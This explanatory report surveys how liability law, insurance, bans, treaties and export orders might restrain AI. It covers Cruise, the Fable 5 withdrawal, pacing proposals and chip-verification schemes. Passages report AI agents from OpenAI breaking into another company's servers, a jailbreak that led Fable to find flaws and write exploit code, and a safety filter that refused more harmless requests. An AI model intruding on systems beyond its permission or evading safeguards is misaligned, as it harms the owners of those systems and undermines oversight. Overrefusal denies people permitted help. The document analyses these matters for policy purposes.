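A court can also order a company to hand over documents and describe its tests, even for a model it uses only internally. But California sued only after the agents had broken into another company's servers and OpenAI had announced the break-in. Smalley reports that the state says it received little beyond published material and redacted correspondence when it asked about other incidents.

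### Cruise leaves and Waymo grows

A driverless car accident has already led to penalties and a withdrawal from service. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

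Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver. Officials said the company had not properly told them about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, and federal fines came to $2 million. These payments were at most about 0.14 per cent of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent. Losing the permit did far more damage, since it stopped the business for months and let a competitor get ahead. General Motors gave the cost of expanding and the competition as its reasons for ending the robotaxi business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The duty to be honest with a regulator about an accident was a major cause of the closure, while liability in the strict sense was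 a minor one.

The competitor was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 by April 2025. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's record over 25 million miles with that of human drivers and found about 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo had an interest in that result, but Swiss Re's business depends on getting such figures right.

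So the accident removed one operator but left a safer one in business. Uber had dropped out in a similar way, selling its self-driving division in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Liability should work this way when a technology is worth having, but it does little for people who want no driverless cars at all. It might likewise make chatbots safer for teenagers, but it would end chatbots for teenagers only if every company stopped offering them.

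### Insurers write AI out of their policies

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures somebody or damages their property. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third is for policies that cover a firm's products. The definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so it would include a shop's customer-service chatbot as well as ChatGPT.

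Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that by July a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. That does not show how many policies contain them. A business whose policy excludes AI losses may also have some cover elsewhere, since policies for cyber attacks, professional errors or company directors can pay for certain AI losses (Jones Day, 2026).

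Insurers avoided nuclear ships partly because there were too few of them to spread the risk. AI has plenty of users, but many of them depend on the same few models. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 a year and set its premiums accordingly. If all the firms use one model and every claim comes from the same fault in it, the insurer can expect no claims in about 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other. The average is still 100 a year, but 10,000 claims in one year could bankrupt the insurer.

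No company seems to have withdrawn an AI product because it couldn't get insurance. Nuclear ships could not enter ports without insurance, but hardly anyone asks a chatbot company for proof of it before using its product. California does require driverless car companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, which Waymo can easily do. The largest AI developers can also operate without insurers. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for AI risks, and the company now has more than 400 times that amount on its balance sheet.

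Insurance exclusions for AI may affect smaller firms sooner than large ones. Hospitals usually want software sellers to be insured, so a start-up with an AI tool for reading scans could lose a sale if its policy excludes AI. That would leave the market to bigger companies, or to start-ups that can get cover from new insurers that specialise in AI and test products before covering them.

### Making developers insure

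Some scholars want governments to require insurance that the market does not. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes rules modelled on those for nuclear power. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable for a catastrophe or a near miss, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance up to that cap. Nobody else would be liable. Trout expects the insurers to act partly as regulators, as they have for reactors, by modelling the risks, inspecting their customers and lobbying for stricter rules.

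One objection is that a liability cap subsidises risk, as the Price-Anderson Act did for American reactors. How much this matters depends on who would otherwise pay for the damage. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI accident that does $200 billion of damage, and liability is capped at $20 billion. A company with $130 billion would expect to lose $130 million a year without the scheme but about $20 million with it, so it would have less reason to be careful. A start-up with $100 million would expect to lose only $100,000 a year without the scheme, but would have to pay a premium of at least $20 million with it. The scheme would therefore restrain small developers but weaken the restraint on large ones, which build the most capable models.

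Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government cover the largest losses and charge each developer a fee based on its risk, so a developer that made its models safer would pay less. The government would estimate this risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. The scheme works only if the estimates are roughly right, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check them against.

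In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a model causes modest harm in a way that could have ended in catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe. He would also apply strict liability to dangerous AI development and require insurance.

For example, suppose that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $10 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, which no company could pay. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. Because the small accident has only a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, a court would have to charge $100 billion when it did, or 10,000 times the actual damage, to make the developer take account of the disaster. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine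 times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so legislatures would probably have to authorize such awards first, and courts might strike down even a statute. The award also depends on the estimated chance of disaster, which a jury that believed the company's expert could set at nearly zero.

Weil's approach has an advantage over a cap because the richest companies have the most to lose under it. The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of case it was designed for, since it involved a significant loss of control but seems to have caused only modest damage.

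### Liability law at the end of 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles for Europe the question that the families are arguing about in San Francisco. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness, and the directive covers psychological harm if doctors recognise it. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, and the company then has to rebut that presumption.

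The directive will give victims whose injuries take a long time to appear up to 25 years to claim, which would have helped the dial painters. But in most countries a company can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, which might have protected the U.S. Radium Corporation. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business.

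A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue people who use AI carelessly, including when the harm is discrimination rather than injury. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of such harms still must rely on each country's own rules.

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI. The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. States have already acted. California's law on companion chatbots lets an injured user sue, and another California law, in force since January 2026, stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. The second law could matter in any suit over AI agents that break into computers on their own.

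In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a family's right to sue under ordinary negligence law, though a future statute might. Goldman noted in 2025 that how the House's ban would affect lawsuits like Garcia's would depend on its final wording.

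### Harm that nobody can be made to pay for

Even a perfect liability law cannot make a company pay more than it has. When Clearview settled a class action over its face database in 2025, it could not afford to pay in cash, so it gave the victims a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. Their compensation will therefore be larger if the business they objected to does well.

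Even the largest AI companies could not pay for the disasters that worry safety researchers. A pandemic started with the help of an AI model could do trillions of dollars of damage, many times what a developer with $130 billion could pay. If a disaster were bad enough to stop the courts from working, they could not make the developer pay.

In other cases, the victim can't find anyone to sue. If criminals use a downloaded model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital may never learn who they were or which model they used. Even if it does, several companies may have modified the model since its developer released it, and that developer may be in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce. By contrast, California could sue over the July break-in because OpenAI had identified its own agents as the intruders.

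A government can also bar people from suing. American law protects a contractor from most claims over a weapon's design if the government approved the specifications, and a civilian injured abroad by an autonomous weapon has almost no chance of compensation from an American court. Insurers could not restrain the army by withdrawing coverage, because the army, like navies with nuclear reactors, would not have any.

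## Whether laws and international agreements can restrain AI

Courts usually act against an AI company only after somebody has been hurt. A legislature can forbid a use of AI before it hurts anyone, and governments can agree not to build a system. So far, narrow bans have been much easier to get than broad ones.

### Bans on single uses

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known list of forbidden uses. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has barred companies and public bodies from using AI to:

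- manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to do significant harm
- score people's behaviour or character and then treat them badly in unrelated matters
- predict that someone will commit a crime, going only by their personality or profile
- build a face database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
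- deduce race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from someone's face or body.

Article 5 also bars police from identifying people in public places as they walk past a camera. But a country can allow this to find missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or locate suspects in serious crimes, normally with approval from a court or an independent authority. Police can search recorded footage under looser rules. Since both kinds of search can use the same cameras and software, an outsider would struggle to tell a lawful system from an unlawful one.

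This problem arose almost at once in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Legal experts argued that this broke Article 5, but that depended partly on whether the police matched faces live or from photographs afterwards.

A company that breaks the EU's AI Act risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators could not impose these fines until August 2025, and many governments missed that month's deadline for naming the regulators. Foreign companies may also ignore the fines. Under older laws, privacy regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total over its face database. Clearview has no office in Europe, disputes the regulators' authority and has reportedly paid little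 or nothing.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act to ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had made such pictures in large numbers. The same amendments postponed most of the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Legislators evidently found it easier to ban a use of AI that hardly anyone would defend than to regulate products that many businesses wanted to sell.

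Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there can use AI for paperwork, but nobody may use it to treat patients or make decisions about their treatment, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The maker of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, responded by blocking users in Illinois. In its message to them, the company complained that the law had not restricted general chatbots, the Associated Press reported.

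The complaint was self-interested but largely right. Someone in Illinois can still discuss their depression with ChatGPT, whose maker does not sell it as a therapist. Restricting the seller's claims was probably enough to end sales of the radium tonic Radithor, but people will use a general chatbot for comfort whatever its maker calls it. For the same reason, the Illinois law does little about companion chatbots for children.

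### Human control of nuclear weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, so restraining them requires agreements between states. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had never made such a statement together before.

Neither leader gave up much, since neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. The statement is not binding, and neither country can check whether the other is following it, because governments closely guard the software in their nuclear command systems. Russia, which has the most warheads, did not take part.

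The statement also does not cover a more likely use of AI, interpreting radar and satellite data for the people who decide. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning would formally remain in control but might have little information besides the machine's assessment. Still, later governments can build on the agreement, and breaking it openly would be embarrassing.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

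An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Since 2014, diplomats have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. The convention offers an encouraging precedent, because in 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had deployed them widely.

In November 2026 the members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. A clear majority backed a proposal to finish a treaty by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted it within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank:

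1. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol", the convention's word for a binding agreement.
2. On Friday the majority offered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
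4. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the members were left with a promise to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that drafting will continue until 2028 and that the experts doing it will recommend whether the result should be binding. Like Løvold, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that puts more weight on Russia's objections in the final hours.

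In 1996 the other delegations persuaded China to give up peaceful nuclear explosions by offering it a clause that required no concession from them. The majority in Geneva tried something similar with Russia, but China had never carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion, whereas Russia had learned in Ukraine how much drones could do. A drone that can finish an attack by itself is especially useful when the enemy jams its radio link. The majority was therefore asking Russia to limit a weapon just as it was becoming more valuable.

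Løvold thinks countries serious about banning autonomous weapons must now seek a ban elsewhere. Supporters of a landmine ban went elsewhere in 1997 and won a treaty that most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they wanted landmines to defend their borders. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could still restrain its members and make the weapons less respectable, but members might leave if they wanted the weapons for their own defense.

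Checking compliance would also be difficult. A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire may differ from one that does not by only a few lines of software. An army could change those lines overnight, so an inspection would not show how the drone would behave the next day.

### How Washington withdrew two AI models

One government acting alone can move much faster. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations, which could use it to defend computer systems.

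Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had to shut both models down for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, who formerly ran AI policy at the White House, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known,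 and that other public models could find them too.

Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July after a nineteen-day absence, although Mythos was at first available only to certain American organisations.

The legal basis for all this was shaky. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, without public consultation. Rozenshtein writes that nobody had used these powers to control access to an AI model before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they cover such access. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model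 itself, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, but the law does not normally count the possibility of extracting a technology as handing it over.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court had little time to rule on the order. A legal theory may therefore only need to look plausible for a few weeks to stop a deployment, if the restricted company obeys the order while disputing it.

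### What the order could not reach

The episode shows that a government can stop a popular AI product. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to its model, and all of them lost it within hours of a single letter. By contrast, opponents of the Rulison blast tried for months to get a court to stop it and failed. A model that runs on its maker's servers is easier to withdraw than radium paint was, because nobody has to collect the product from the customers.

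But the order did not remove the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same attack code. Among those tested was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that the Commerce Department could not simply instruct. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though the government's decision to lift the controls is consistent with it.

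Governments have even less power over open-weight models once people have downloaded them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points. The US government might also struggle to forbid people from publishing them. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left it little legal room to do so.

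The withdrawal also made other companies more cautious. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice, although the President's 2 June order called for a voluntary scheme and disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the scheme's rules were still secret in October, so outsiders could not tell which models they covered.

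Critics objected to this for different reasons. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limiting releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed a single report, without an agreed test. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, fears that a president could use secret approvals to reward friends and punish enemies. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, which made it harder to believe that safety was the only motive.

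Congress could answer some of these objections with a public standard and a right of appeal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both companies want a formal process. In July, two House members, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), though the order would come too late to prevent that incident.

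### Proposals to slow the strongest models

Some people inside the industry want limits on development as well as release. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. He rejects a complete pause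 as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might overtake democracies.

Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The fear is that each model will speed up work on its successor until people can no longer follow what is happening. As a first step, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have expected the promise to be expensive.

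Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that AI, once it is improving itself, might need six more generations to reach a decisive level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would add 12 to 18 months, a more serious delay, though researchers could keep using the older models in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several parts of the plan but thinks even the best current safety practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

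Sacks attacked the November plan from the other direction, calling it "regulatory capture", according to a December Axios report. He meant that a company was trying to get rules written for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is much friendlier to regulation but had a related worry about the September essay. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and did not want the industry to police itself.

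The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, who were trying to catch Anthropic, had responded favourably to the plan in September. That counts against the suspicion that it mainly serves Anthropic, which might want everyone to slow down while it is ahead, though all three companies could benefit from rules that a new competitor could not afford to follow. Amodei's support for leaving state safety laws and ordinary liability in place also makes the proposal less convenient for Anthropic than most industry plans.

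For now, the US government prefers voluntary commitments to binding rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

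On 30 November Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to win support for a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 cannot pass laws, so the compact would probably resemble the statement from Lima, with more signatories and more topics. Governments could agree to it fairly easily, but they would still have to settle what human control requires and who would check it.

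### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Other proposals would forbid the most dangerous systems. The most detailed is a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues. The institute expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and people could keep using existing AI.

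The draft would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require governments to monitor those above 10²². Anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which companies used widely for AI in 2024, would have to put it in a monitored facility.

The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training runs. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in real training. Sixteen would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ in training, so a group that hid a cluster just under the size limit would need about five years to complete a forbidden run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the same training threshold in about seven hours.

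This margin would shrink as methods improved. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, the hidden cluster could do in about seven months what had previously taken five years. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, which governments would find much harder to detect than a data centre because it might need only a few people and little equipment.

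### What inspectors could check

The 1972 ban on biological weapons did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons, partly in institutes that also did legitimate medical research. Limits on AI would also be hard to verify, because the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a translation service.

New advanced chips are fairly easy to track because the few factories that make nearly all of them depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. An agreement could require each chip to have a registered owner and let inspectors count the chips on site. But chips already in use would be harder to find. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Its middle estimate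 was 140,000, enough for more than 8,000 clusters at the draft treaty's limit.

The largest sites are hard to hide partly because they use so much electricity. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a city of more than 100,000 homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, the cooling equipment and often the power lines. But sixteen H100s use only about 22 kilowatts, as much as about 18 American homes, and could sit unnoticed in an office.

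Neither method shows what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally store a record of the model it is working on. The company would separately report how it had trained its models. An inspector would pick some chips at random and check that their records matched the report.

An inspector could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. An inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If the run used only 100 chips, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. The method also depends on chips that their owners cannot secretly alter, and it cannot find undeclared data centres.

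*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a later study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends combining six kinds of check so that anyone breaking an agreement would have to defeat all of them. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI development and deployment that involve thousands of advanced chips. They warn that some of the equipment does not exist yet and that nobody has tested other parts against a determined opponent.

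| Activity | How inspectors might check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Factory and sales records, visits to count them | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Running a large data centre | Satellite pictures, electricity use | They do not show what the chips are doing |
| Training a large model | Records stored by chips, attached monitoring devices | Some of the equipment is unbuilt or untested |
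| Training a small model | Mostly informants | It fits in an ordinary building |
| Using a finished model internally | Monitoring devices, interviews with staff | It looks like ordinary use and involves trade secrets |
| Copying a model | Mostly informants | The copy fits on a small disk |

Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use. Companies now improve a model partly by having it attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good answers, so the model spends much of its training generating text, as it does for customers. An inspector who saw only the chips' activity might not be able to tell the two apart. If a company used its best model to design the next one, the inspector would need to know what the model was writing, which is what the company would least want a rival country to see.

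A limit on operations applies to any large run, whatever the model is for, so it reduces the need to judge purpose, as the 150-kiloton limit did for nuclear explosions. It would also forbid some harmless work unless the parties agreed on exceptions, and each exception would require them to judge purpose again.

### Whether states would agree in time

Governments mostly accepted limits on nuclear explosions when they had little to gain from further explosions. But each year companies earn more from AI and militaries use it for more tasks, so governments would give up more by agreeing to limits later than by agreeing now.

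Waiting would also make an agreement harder to verify, because more efficient methods keep reducing the number of chips that dangerous training needs. Governments could start building the monitoring equipment now without agreeing to stop anything, as the employees' letter in effect suggests, so that they would have it if they later decided to stop.

People who want a halt reply that superintelligence differs from earlier weapons because it would be worthless to a government that could not control it. If so, states might refuse it even when it seems most valuable. How much this restrains states depends on how likely they think they are to lose control of it.

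Suppose two governments each value a superintelligence they can control at 100. Each would lose 100 if its rival got one first, and 1,000 if anyone's system escaped control. If both stop, each gets zero. A government that secretly carried on alone would expect 100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of an escape. This is positive only if *p* is below about 9 per cent, so a government that thought an escape was likelier than that would have no reason to cheat.

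A government that sincerely feared superintelligence might still break an agreement to stop developing it. If it believed its rival was secretly continuing, it would already face the danger of an AI escaping control, and by racing it could at least avoid being certain to finish second. This reasoning assumes that a second competitor would not make an escape more likely, which it probably would. Such governments would therefore still need verification, mainly to reassure one another.

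The leading governments do not yet seem to share that fear. At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. By 2 October, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers, and Amodei had called for coordination with China. But that day, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the President had rejected the idea.
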